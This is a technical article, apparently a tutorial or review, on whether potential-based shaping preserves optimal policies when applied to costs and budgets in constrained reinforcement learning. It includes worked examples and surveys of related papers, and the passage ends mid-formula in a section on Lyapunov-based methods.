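# Potential-based shaping in constrained reinforcement learning: when its guarantee holds for costs and budgets

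## What shaping guarantees, and what a cost budget adds

Potential-based shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and collecting a numerical reward. In many tasks the reward comes rarely or late, so designers often add a second, more frequent signal to guide the learning. The added signal can easily change what the agent ends up doing. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a kind of signal that cannot cause such a change. It assigns a number to each state and tracks how that number rises and falls as the agent moves between states.

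In safe reinforcement learning, the agent incurs costs as well as earning rewards, and its total cost must stay within a budget. A walking robot, for instance, might incur one unit of cost for every time step in which it exceeds a speed limit. Costs can be as sparse and delayed as rewards, which is a reason to shape them too, but it is not obvious that the 1999 guarantee still holds when costs are shaped.

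### Returns and the 1999 theorem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice. At step t the agent is in a state s_t and picks an action a_t. It then moves to a new state s_(t+1), with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and collects a reward R_t. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it may name one action per state or give several actions a probability each. The return of a run is the discounted sum

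R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its face value. J_R(π) stands for the expected return of a policy π, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J_R. As long as γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the sum is finite even for a run that never ends. Endless runs are the setting of the original theorem; episodes that stop need extra conditions.

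Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the danger of careless shaping in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the failure with a few states leading to a goal worth 100 and a reward of −1 for every step. If each forward step also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1 in total, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

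The cure is to take the bonus back whenever the agent retreats. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for a move from s to s′ the shaping term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along Klassen's states and no discounting, the forward step still gains 3 but the backward step loses 3, so the round trip returns to its original value of −2. More generally, the theorem guarantees that for any fixed, bounded Φ, a policy is optimal for the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal for the original one.

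The proof takes a few lines. Follow any run for N steps and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + … + [γ^N Φ(s_N) − γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1))].

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with the same power of γ, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. This leaves γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). Since Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as N grows, and the return of the run changes by −Φ(s_0). The policy doesn't affect the start state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, −E[Φ(s_0)], and the best policy is still the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the argument in this form and compares it to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy a journey takes depends only on its end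 points.

Because the shaping terms cancel, shaping preserves the gaps in expected return between policies as well as which policy is best. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal, by the same margin, for the original. The argument also works from any state along the way. Under any policy, as Klassen notes, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both V(s), the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a), the expected return after first taking action a there, so the values of all actions available in a state shift by the same amount and keep their order.

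That drop is also why shaping helps. If Φ(s) equaled the best achievable return from s, the optimal shaped values would be zero everywhere, leaving little to learn. Designers therefore try to guess those returns. In the grid world of the 1999 paper, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8, the guess was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2003 result by Wiewiora, which shows that Q-learning with a table of values, shaped by Φ and started from zero, makes the same updates as unshaped Q-learning started from Φ(s). A potential can therefore be read as a first guess at the values, which experience then corrects.

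Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary, since any other addition may lead to a suboptimal policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". This result applies when the designer knows nothing about how actions move the agent between states. Every non-potential bonus can then lead to a suboptimal policy in some possible environment, but not necessarily in the one at hand. Bahrpeyma warns against reading the theorem as if all useful shaping had to take the potential form.

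Designers usually know something about which transitions are possible. In a grid world, for example, they know that an agent can't jump between distant cells. The 1999 proof assumed that any state might follow any other, so it left open whether such knowledge would make other shaping terms safe. Jenner and colleagues showed that it often does not. Even when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, potential shaping is still the only additive term that is sure to preserve the optimal policies, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

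### Adding a budget

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with a second signal, the cost, and a limit d on its total. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out the theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as high throughput and short delays, who optimises one and keeps the others within bounds. With J_C(π) for the expected discounted total cost of a policy, the problem is to

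maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The policies that satisfy the inequality form the feasible set, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) labels Π_safe. An exercise in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a budget of 8 and compares two policies, one with a return of 90 and a cost of 12, the other with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first policy, but a CMDP rules it out because its cost exceeds the budget.

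The limit applies to the average cost across episodes. Limiting the cost of each episode is a different kind of constraint. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy has no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it passes, even though the cost in those ten episodes is four times the budget.

Most of what follows uses a small invented example with γ = 0.9 and d = 3. From the start state s0, the agent can take either of two routes to a goal, where it stays forever with no further reward or cost.

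- The short route earns 10 and passes through a hazard state h. Leaving h costs 10, and because this happens one step after the start, it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- The long route goes round the hazard. It earns 6 and costs nothing.

The rewards of 10 and 6 are already discounted back to the start. Without the budget, the best policy is always to take the short route. That policy violates the budget, since its cost of 9 exceeds 3, but the agent can still earn more than the long route's 6 by randomising. If it takes the short route with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 9p. The budget requires 9p ≤ 3, so the best choice is p = 1/3.

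| Policy at s0 | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within budget of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 10 | 9 | No |
| Always long | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Short with probability 1/3 | 7.33 | 3 | Yes |

### The price of cost

Most algorithms for CMDPs do not search the feasible set directly. They put a price on cost. The Lagrangian of the problem is

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier, the price per unit of cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between two steps. One step improves the policy at the current price. The other adjusts the price, which tends to rise while the policy is over budget and fall while it is under. If at least one policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), solving this two-sided problem is equivalent to solving the original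 one, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalls. In the running example the long route, at a cost of 0, meets the condition.

For that example, the Lagrangian is 6 + 3λ + (4 − 9λ)p. The agent should always take the short route when λ is below 4/9 and always the long one when λ is above 4/9. At exactly 4/9, the Lagrangian is 7.33 for every p, which is the value of the constrained optimum. One more unit of budget would allow p to rise by 1/9, adding 4/9 to the reward, so this λ equals the reward gained per extra unit of budget.

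So no fixed multiplier on the cost singles out p = 1/3. This is why even a carefully chosen penalty is not equivalent to a constraint. Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that fixing the multiplier turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the CMDP, as here, then solving that MDP can return the wrong policy even when the multiplier is right. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

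The same difficulty arises in training. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions whose best policy picks each action half the time. When the policy changed slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy settled at one half. When the speeds were reversed, it kept swinging between the two extremes. He notes with some surprise that nearly all the learning papers with two speeds use this second arrangement. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* cautions that with neural networks, a Lagrangian method no longer guarantees even that the average cost stays within the limit.

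### Why the best policy randomises and depends on the start

Randomising is a standard feature of CMDPs. Szepesvári lists it among their differences from MDPs and credits the result to Altman. Without randomising, an agent can lose as much as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy. A policy that depends only on the current state is enough, and it needs little randomisation. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation would. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to mix two actions in only one state, which is s0 in the running example.

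The other difference, which matters more for shaping, is that a CMDP may have no single policy that is best from every start state, as an MDP can. The budget applies to an average over all starts, so what one start uses up is not available to another. In Szepesvári's illustration, there is a left state and a right state. Moving right from the left state earns a reward of 1 but counts −1 towards the constraint, while staying in the right state counts +1. The constraint total, averaged over starts, must not fall below zero. He sets γ = 0, so only the first step matters. An agent that always starts on the left must then stay there. If it starts on the left three times in four, it may move right with probability 1/3, because the runs that start on the right raise the average.

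The running example behaves the same way. If half of all runs begin at the goal, where the cost is zero, the agent can take the short route from s0 with probability p = 2/3 and still average a cost of 3. If instead one run in ten begins in the hazard state, those runs use up 1 unit of the budget before the agent makes a choice, and p has to fall to about 0.25. An unconstrained agent would take the short route from s0 in all of these cases.

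Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study the practical consequence that changing the distribution of start states can require solving the whole problem again. A policy that remembers its start state would avoid this, but they point out that finding one means solving a separate problem for every start state, which is impractical when there are many. This dependence on the start distribution is awkward for shaping because a potential changes the total only through its value at the start state.

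### Differences and levels

To improve its policy, an algorithm must predict which actions will lead to high costs before those costs arrive. It therefore learns a cost critic, which is an estimate V_C(s) of the discounted future cost from state s, or Q_C(s, a) of that cost after taking action a in s. These are V and Q with cost in place of reward, and the algorithm learns them in the same way, from the cost of each step plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The difference Q_C − V_C is the cost advantage, which measures how much more an action is expected to cost than the policy's average in that state.

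In the running example, V_C(s0) is 3 under the optimal policy. The short route has a Q_C of 9, so its cost advantage is +6, and its reward advantage is +2.67. The long route has a Q_C of 0, so its cost advantage is −3, and its reward advantage is −1.33. With a weight of 4/9 on cost, the weighted cost advantage equals the reward advantage for both routes, so the algorithm doesn't push the policy toward either one.

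A Lagrangian method thus uses cost in two ways. The policy step uses the cost advantage to compare actions, and the multiplier step compares total cost with the limit. In the code that Bista provides, the multiplier update starts from the observed cost minus the cost limit. A constant shared by all policies or all actions cancels out when actions are compared, but not when the total is compared with the limit.

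The 1999 theorem concerns only the differences between policies' returns, which determine the best policy and don't change when the same constant is added to every return. A budget compares a total with a fixed number, so a constant added to every policy's cost can change which policies are allowed. In the running example, subtracting 2 from every policy's expected cost while leaving d at 3 keeps the policies in the same order, but the constraint becomes 9p − 2 ≤ 3. The agent can then take the short route with probability 5/9, which earns 8.22 at a real expected cost of 5. Adding 2 instead lowers p to 1/9, and the agent gives up reward to offset 2 units of cost that it never incurs. Shaping the cost with a potential shifts the totals by such a constant, so the designer has to decide whether to shift the budget with them.

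## The case for shaping costs with a potential

Violations are usually rare, so an agent learns about them slowly from the raw cost. If entering a certain state leads to a violation one time in a hundred, the agent must enter that state about a hundred times, on average, to see a nonzero cost. It also learns only from violations that the budget is meant to limit. Designers often know in advance roughly which states are dangerous. They can use a potential to add that knowledge to the cost signal, and the constraint keeps its meaning as long as they adjust the budget to match.

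### Charging for approach, refunding retreat

A designer can choose a potential Φ that is high in states near danger and low elsewhere, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the cost of each move from s to s′. A step towards danger then adds cost immediately, whether or not a violation follows, and a step away subtracts cost. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* for costs that stay at zero until a violation occurs. They were concerned that when designers attach a large penalty to each violation to keep violations rare, the agent may settle on a needlessly cautious policy early in training, which slows its exploration.

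Unlike a simple penalty for being near danger, shaping with a potential later subtracts the cost it adds. Suppose a robot's route runs along a ledge. If every step near the edge adds a cost of 0.5, a long walk without accidents can use up the whole budget, and the constraint then limits time near ledges instead of falls. A potential adds cost as the robot approaches the ledge and subtracts it by the time the robot has left. If Φ is zero at the start and again beyond the ledge, the discounted additions and subtractions cancel exactly, so only falls count toward the budget.

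Shaping makes some costs negative, which the definition of a CMDP allows. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines a cost, like a reward, as any function that assigns a real number to a transition.

The charges and refunds need not match step by step. At γ = 0.9, a move from potential 0 to potential 1 adds 0.9 to the cost, and the move back subtracts 1. The refund arrives one step later, so it counts for only 0.9 in the discounted total and the loop nets zero. Bahrpeyma corrects a common misstatement on this point, noting that individual moves around a cycle can carry nonzero shaping terms and that the theorem rules out improving a policy's discounted return by looping. A budget on undiscounted sums would count the 0.1 difference, which is one reason such budgets need separate treatment.

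### The shaped cost identity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a lemma that lists the effect of shaping on every quantity that matters here. The lemma is about rewards, but its proof never uses the fact that the agent wants them, so it applies equally to costs. Over an endless run with γ below 1, the shaping terms cancel as in the 1999 theorem and lower the run's discounted cost by Φ(s0). Averaging over runs gives the shaped cost identity:

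J_C′(π) = J_C(π) − E[Φ(s0)].

As with rewards, Φ must be bounded. If it could grow by a factor of 1/γ at every step, shaping would leave a remainder that might differ between policies.

What this means for a constraint is a short derivation from the lemma, not part of it. A limit d′ on the shaped cost allows exactly those policies for which J_C(π) ≤ d′ + E[Φ(s0)]. Setting

d′ = d − E[Φ(s0)]

therefore restores the original feasible set, and with it the original optimal policies, for any bounded Φ. This is the budget shift.

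An unshifted limit leaves the feasible set unchanged if no policy's cost lies between the intended limit and the effective one, for example when the budget is so high that every policy meets it. But a useful budget usually lies within the range of achievable costs. Randomised policies can achieve every cost in that range, so any error in the shift changes the feasible set.

Forgetting to shift the limit tends to make the constraint too loose. A useful potential for costs estimates future cost, so it is usually positive at the start, and leaving the limit at d then allows a real expected cost of d + E[Φ(s0)]. A designer who expects more danger and picks a higher Φ(s0) loosens the constraint further. Correcting the limit requires no model of the environment, because the designer knows Φ and can average it over the start states that occur in training.

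### The running example, shaped

In the running example, let Φ(s0) = 2, Φ(h) = 10 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The potential of h is exactly the cost of leaving it, while the potential of s0 is a rough guess.

| Move | Original cost | Shaping term | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From s0 into the hazard h | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| From h to the goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| From s0 onto the long route | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |

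The short route now has a discounted cost of 7 and the long route a cost of −2, each 2 less than before. Shaping also makes the danger show up earlier in the cost signal. In the raw signal, both routes have zero cost on the first step, and the agent learns of the danger only when it leaves h. In the shaped signal, the routes' costs already differ by 9 on the first step, which is the full difference between their discounted costs. For the optimal policy, V_C(s0) falls from 3 to 1, and the cost advantages of the two routes stay at +6 and −3.

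If the agent takes the short route with probability p, its expected shaped cost is 9p − 2, which is 2 below the real cost, as in the earlier example that subtracted 2 from every policy's cost. If the limit stays at 3, the agent can again choose p = 5/9, with a real expected cost of 5. Lowering the limit to 1 restores the original optimum of p = 1/3.

The size of the shift depends on where runs begin. If half of them begin at the goal, where Φ is zero, the average potential is 1 and the correct limit is 2, which gives p = 2/3 as in the unshaped problem. If one run in ten begins in the hazard state, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, and the limit should be 0.2. A designer who kept the limit at 1 would allow p ≈ 0.35 and a real cost of 3.8. The optimal policy of a CMDP already depends on the start distribution, and with shaping the designer must also update the limit when that distribution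 changes.

### The same result from visit counts

A second proof makes it clear why both sides of the constraint have to move. Let x(s, a) be the discounted visit count of a state and action, meaning the expected number of times the agent takes a in s, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t. The expected cost is a weighted sum of these counts, so the constraint is a linear inequality:

Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d.

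The counts cannot take arbitrary values, because an agent can only leave a state that it started in or moved into. Every state s therefore has a flow equation,

Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_(u,b) P(s | u, b) x(u, b),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | u, b) is the probability that action b in state u leads to s. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) presents constrained reinforcement learning in this form, as a linear program over visit counts.

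Now rearrange each flow equation so that only −μ(s) stands on the right, multiply it by Φ(s), and add all of them to the cost inequality. On the left, the weight on x(s, a) becomes

c(s, a) + γ Σ_(s′) P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

which is the expected shaped cost. On the right, d becomes d − Σ μ(s)Φ(s), which is the shifted budget. Adding an equation to an inequality leaves its solutions unchanged, provided that both sides of the equation go in. A designer who shapes the cost and keeps the old budget has added only the left side.

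The running example has three counts that matter: x_short and x_long for the two choices at s0, and x_h for the hazard state. The flow equations are x_short + x_long = 1 and x_h = 0.9 x_short, and the constraint is 10 x_h ≤ 3. Adding 2 times the equation for s0 and 10 times the equation for h gives

7 x_short − 2 x_long ≤ 1.

The weights are the shaped costs of the two routes, and the right side is the shifted budget. The count for the hazard state no longer appears, so the constraint depends only on what the agent does at s0.

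*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* simplifies its linear program by setting the limit to zero. Shaping the cost with a potential Φ changes that limit to −E[Φ(s0)], which is zero only if the potential averages zero over the start states.

### Potentials that need no shift

If the potential is zero in every start state, the budget does not need to change. Skalse and colleagues call a potential k-initial if it has the same value k in every start state. Shaping with such a potential lowers the discounted return of each run by exactly k, which preserves the differences between individual runs as well as between averages. With k = 0, shaping a cost changes when the agent incurs it but leaves each run's discounted total the same.

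They also prove the converse. If a change to the reward leaves the return of every possible run from the start unchanged, it must be shaping with a zero-initial potential, apart from changes to transitions the agent can never reach. The 1999 necessity result concerned a designer who doesn't know how the environment works, whereas this one holds within a single known environment. For costs, this means that shaping with a zero-initial potential is the only way to move a cost to other time steps without changing any run's discounted total.

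In the running example, lowering Φ(s0) from 2 to 0 is enough. Entering the hazard then costs 9, leaving it costs 0, and the long route costs 0. The totals are the original 9 and 0, so the budget stays at 3, and the agent still learns about the danger on its first step.

Another way to reach zero at the start is to subtract Φ(s0) from the potential of every state, but this is riskier. Subtracting 2 everywhere adds (1 − γ) × 2 = 0.2 to the cost of each step, including the steps after the agent reaches the goal. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to the missing 2. If training stops the run at the goal, most of them are left out, and the short route appears to cost 7.38 instead of 9. Skalse and colleagues' definition excludes this case by requiring the potential to be zero in terminal states.

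Zero-initial potentials can also be less useful when runs can begin in dangerous states. If some runs start in h, Φ(h) must be zero, which makes the potential in the running example useless. If runs can start anywhere, Φ must be zero everywhere. In such cases, it is better to keep an informative potential and shift the budget by its average, at least when the limit applies to average cost.

### Reward and cost as two objectives

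A CMDP can also be seen as a problem with two objectives, high reward and low cost. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the Pareto-optimal policies of multi-objective problems, those that no other policy can beat on one objective without doing worse on another. Each objective may have its own potential, because the cancellation argument applies to each one separately.

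Their theorem involves no budget, and the running example shows what changes when there is one. Every value of p gives a Pareto-optimal policy, and these policies form a straight line from a cost of 0 and a reward of 6 to a cost of 9 and a reward of 10. Shaping lowers every policy's cost by 2 and leaves its reward unchanged, so the trade-offs between policies stay the same. But a cost limit of 3 selects p = 1/3 before shaping and p = 5/9 after it. To keep selecting p = 1/3, the limit must also fall by 2, to 1.

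Mannion and colleagues tested their result in Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world in which a submarine looks for treasure and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. They trained Q-learning agents on 100 weightings of time against treasure, once without shaping, once with a helpful potential and once with a misleading one that drew the submarine towards a corner far from any treasure. In a version of the task where weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy, the agents learned all ten such policies in each condition. The helpful potential sped up learning and the misleading one slowed it.

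In the original version, all three conditions ended with the same two policies, for the nearest and the farthest treasure, because a weighted sum cannot select the ones in between. A fixed weight on cost has the same limitation in a CMDP, and shaping doesn't remove it. With the helpful potential, agents found more of the intermediate policies during training but still converged on the two extremes.

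Potential-based shaping also keeps the objectives distinct, as a budget requires, whereas other transformations may not. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn several rewards from human comparisons, where the person may also call two runs incomparable. They show that, for two objectives, these comparisons don't determine the scale of the conflict between the objectives or which objective is which. A policy that is optimal for some weighting of the learned rewards is still optimal for some weighting of the true ones. But a budget would be useless if the objectives were swapped, because it could limit the reward instead of the cost.

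### Theorems about constrained problems

Published theorems for CMDPs come close to the budget shift in several ways. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a 2022 paper, states that shaping the reward with a potential leaves the optimal policy of a CMDP unchanged. The paper does not shape the safety requirements.

A designer could instead put knowledge of danger into the reward, without having to shift the budget. At a fixed multiplier λ, shaping the reward with −λΦ produces the same combined signal as shaping the cost with Φ. The reason to shape the cost is that this also gives a denser signal to the cost critic, which learns from the cost alone.

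Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a closer parallel. It uses an expert's behaviour and a known reward to infer which costs would explain why the expert passes up actions that would earn more reward. A lemma in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that every such cost is a sum of two parts. The first grows with an action's reward advantage, so that actions that would earn more reward carry a cost. The second has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)] for some function V of the state, which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −V. The paper calls it a cost-shaping operator.

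The budget partly restricts this function V. If the expert passes up a higher-reward action, the expert's expected total cost must equal the limit. It follows from the lemma that, for an expert who does not randomise, this total is the average of V over the start states. The budget therefore fixes that average but leaves V otherwise free, which agrees with the shaped cost identity.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the corresponding question for rewards and shows that the possible shaping terms are the combinations of flow equations used in the second proof. If the expert also values randomness in its actions and no constraint is active, its behaviour determines the reward up to shaping. This no longer holds once the expert is at the cost limit, because adding a positive multiple of the cost to the reward would explain the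 same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) catalogues many more invariances but leaves environments with constraints to future work.

*Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) proves a theorem about cost shaping for an agent that minimises its cost without a budget. In that setting, shaping preserves the optimal policy if the shaped cost is bounded from below and meets a compactness condition that ensures an optimal policy exists. The paper also notes that adding a constant to a cost to make it non-negative does not affect the optimal policy. Under a budget, adding a constant needs the same care as shaping, because a constant b added to every step raises the discounted total by b/(1 − γ), and the limit has to rise by the same amount. At γ = 0.9, adding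 0.1 per step raises the total by 1.

### How much faster the agent learns

None of these results establishes that shaping will help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the speed of learning depends on which potential the designer picks, even though the guarantee holds for any of them.

*Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) limits how much shaping can help, by one measure. The measure is the reward that an agent must expect to give up on its way from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. A lower value means that the rewards are more informative. Shaping can change this value by at most a factor of two, provided that the value is finite and the best average reward is below the maximum reward per step. The theorem is about rewards, and the "cost" in the paper's title is lost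 reward, so the result is only a rough guide for safety costs.

Quint and colleagues provide the most direct test of shaping the costs themselves. They describe each constraint with a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a run one symbol at a time and enters a special state when the run violates the constraint. One of their constraints forbids dithering, defined as moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. After left, right, left, the automaton is in a state one move away from a violation. The raw cost is typically zero until the violation happens, but the automaton's state shows how close a violation is, so they base the potential on that state.

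With q for the automaton's state, their potential is

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/T_base),

where T(q) is the expected number of steps from q to the next violation under the current policy. They set T_base to the length of an episode divided by the cost limit. For an episode of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, T_base would be 40, so the potential would be 1/2 when a violation is 40 steps away on average, 1/4 at 80 steps, and close to 1 just before a violation. They multiply the shaping term by a factor β before adding it to the cost. They estimate T(q) from past runs and update it only between episodes, so that the potential stays fixed within each one.

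Quint and colleagues chose the potential form to leave the constrained problem unchanged, and they cite the 1999 theorem for it. By the identity above, leaving the problem unchanged also requires shifting the budget, which they do not mention. The shift is easy to work out in their design because the automaton begins every episode in the same state q0, so the potential is constant over start states and the discounted shift is βΦ(q0). Since Φ never exceeds 1, the shift is at most β, which is small next to a limit of 25 unless β is large. The shift changes during training because Φ depends on the policy and falls as violations become rarer.

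Quint and colleagues ran their main experiments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, using a Lagrangian version of the learning algorithm PPO with an expected cost limit of 25. The robots have to reach a goal area, press buttons or push a box. The automaton takes as input the distance to the nearest hazard, divided into ten levels, and contact counts as a violation. Besides shaping the cost, they tried state augmentation, giving the agent the automaton's state as an extra input.

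State augmentation consistently beat the baseline across penalty levels. Cost shaping raised the return at a given cost only when the penalty was small, where return and cost were both high. This is a weak result for cost shaping, because it was motivated by the worry that large penalties make agents too cautious. Combining the two techniques also helped more at high cost and high return.

The paper's most striking results come from state augmentation, which gives the agent an extra input, not from cost shaping. A table compares agents with and without augmentation on twelve Safety Gym tasks, and neither group uses the shaped cost. With augmentation, the cost accumulated over training, relative to an unconstrained agent, fell in eleven of the twelve tasks. In one box-pushing task, it fell from 0.543 to 0.061.

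In all the Safety Gym experiments, Quint and colleagues counted violations as the environment records them, so their safety figures contain no refunds from shaping and the comparison between shaped and unshaped agents is fair.

They also ran tests on Atari games with a fixed penalty and no cost limit, so the budget shift does not apply there. For each of eight combinations of game and constraint, they looked for the settings with the fewest violations. Those settings included the shaped cost in three of the eight combinations. The count was also three when they selected for the highest reward instead.

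A third set of experiments used simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. On a running robot with a rule against dithering, violations fell from 83 per episode without the method to 17 at the largest penalty, while the reward fell from 1,555 to 639. A moderate penalty reduced violations to 62 and raised the reward to 2,524. Every constrained agent trained with the shaped cost and none with the raw cost, so the effect of shaping cannot be separated from the effects of the penalty and the extra input.

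## The case for changing the cost on purpose

Potential-based shaping with a shifted budget leaves the feasible set unchanged, so it doesn't protect against errors in the agent's cost estimates. The best policy in a CMDP is usually at the limit, so a small error can push the real cost over it. In the running example, the optimal policy has an expected cost of exactly 3, which is the limit. If the cost critic estimates the short route's cost as 8 instead of 9, the agent takes that route with probability 3/8, and its real expected cost is about 3.4. Some researchers therefore give up invariance and raise the cost on purpose where they expect danger, so that the agent stays below the real limit.

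### A guarantee in one direction

Let Δ(s, a, s′) be an extra cost that is never negative, and let J_C⁺ be the expected discounted total of the original cost plus Δ. Then

J_C⁺(π) = J_C(π) + E[Δ_0 + γΔ_1 + γ²Δ_2 + …] ≥ J_C(π).

Any policy with J_C⁺(π) ≤ d therefore also has J_C(π) ≤ d, so the extra cost cannot enlarge the feasible set. It can shrink the set, because a policy may meet the budget under the original cost but exceed it once the extra cost is added.

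This guarantee requires no particular form for Δ and no shift in the budget. The inequality holds in every run, with or without discounting, and wherever an episode stops. If the designer guesses wrong about where the danger lies, the agent gets less reward, but the constraint cannot become looser, whereas a potential can loosen it if the budget isn't shifted to match.

In the running example, suppose entering the hazard state h costs an extra 2. The short route then costs 11, and the budget requires 11p ≤ 3, so the agent takes it with probability p = 3/11. The real cost falls to 2.45 and the return to 7.09. The last column of the table gives the real cost when the critic underestimates the short route's cost by 1.

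| Extra cost for entering h | Probability of short route | Return | Real cost | Real cost with a critic that is 1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 7.33 | 3.00 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 7.09 | 2.45 | 2.70 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 6.67 | 1.50 | 1.59 |

An extra cost of 2 protects the agent against underestimates of up to 2. If the underestimate is larger, the real cost exceeds 3 again, because the guarantee applies to true expected totals, not the critic's estimates.

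The guarantee is also empty when no policy can meet the new budget. Suppose runs never end and every step costs an extra 1, even after the agent reaches the goal. Every policy's discounted total cost then rises by 10, so none can stay within the budget of 3. The agent's behavior then depends on how its algorithm handles a constraint it cannot satisfy.

### Charging for predicted danger

*Constrained Policy Optimization* used such an extra cost in 2017. The paper's algorithm, CPO, updates the policy using approximations, and their errors can push the new policy over the limit. As a safety factor, the paper constrains the original cost plus Δ. Simulated robots incur a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe state, and Δ is the estimated probability that the robot will enter one within the next T steps. A small neural network, updated at every iteration, learns this probability. T was 5 for a point-shaped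 robot running in a circle and 20 for four-legged and humanoid robots.

Like a potential, this Δ turns a sparse cost into a dense one, but it applies again at every step and is never subtracted later. Suppose a violation is 20 steps away and the network predicts it with probability 1. With T = 20, the robot accumulates a cost of about 20 on the way and 1 for the violation itself. If the designer used the same probability as a potential, shaping would add about 1 in total as the danger approached and subtract it when the robot moved away. The limit in the two circle tasks with T = 20 was 10, so a single approach could exhaust the budget before any violation occurred.

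In another task, where a four-legged robot collected apples and avoided bombs under a limit of 0.2, the paper reduced the weight on Δ from 1 to 0.01. Even at that weight, twenty warnings made with full certainty add 0.2, which is the entire limit.

An ablation compared CPO with and without the extra cost and scored both on the original cost. The extra cost made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. But CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without the extra cost, so the improvement was small.

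The paper's main comparisons with other algorithms use the shaped cost, except in one task that was too short to need shaping. A robot that stays within the limit on the shaped cost also stays within it on the original cost, but one that exceeds the limit on the shaped cost may not have exceeded it on the original. The paper reports that a rival method with a learned multiplier often exceeded the limit, and some of that excess may be cost added by shaping rather than actual violations. Where CPO followed the limit almost exactly, its original cost was lower, but these comparisons don't show by how much.

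### A limit in every state

A second approach replaces the single limit on total cost with a stricter condition in every state. It comes from control theory, where a Lyapunov function assigns each state a number, like an amount of energy, that a stable system gradually loses. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to cost budgets. They choose a function L that is never negative, is zero once the episode has ended, and is at most d at the start state. A policy is acceptable if, in every state s,

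E[c(s) + γL(s′)] ≤ L(s),

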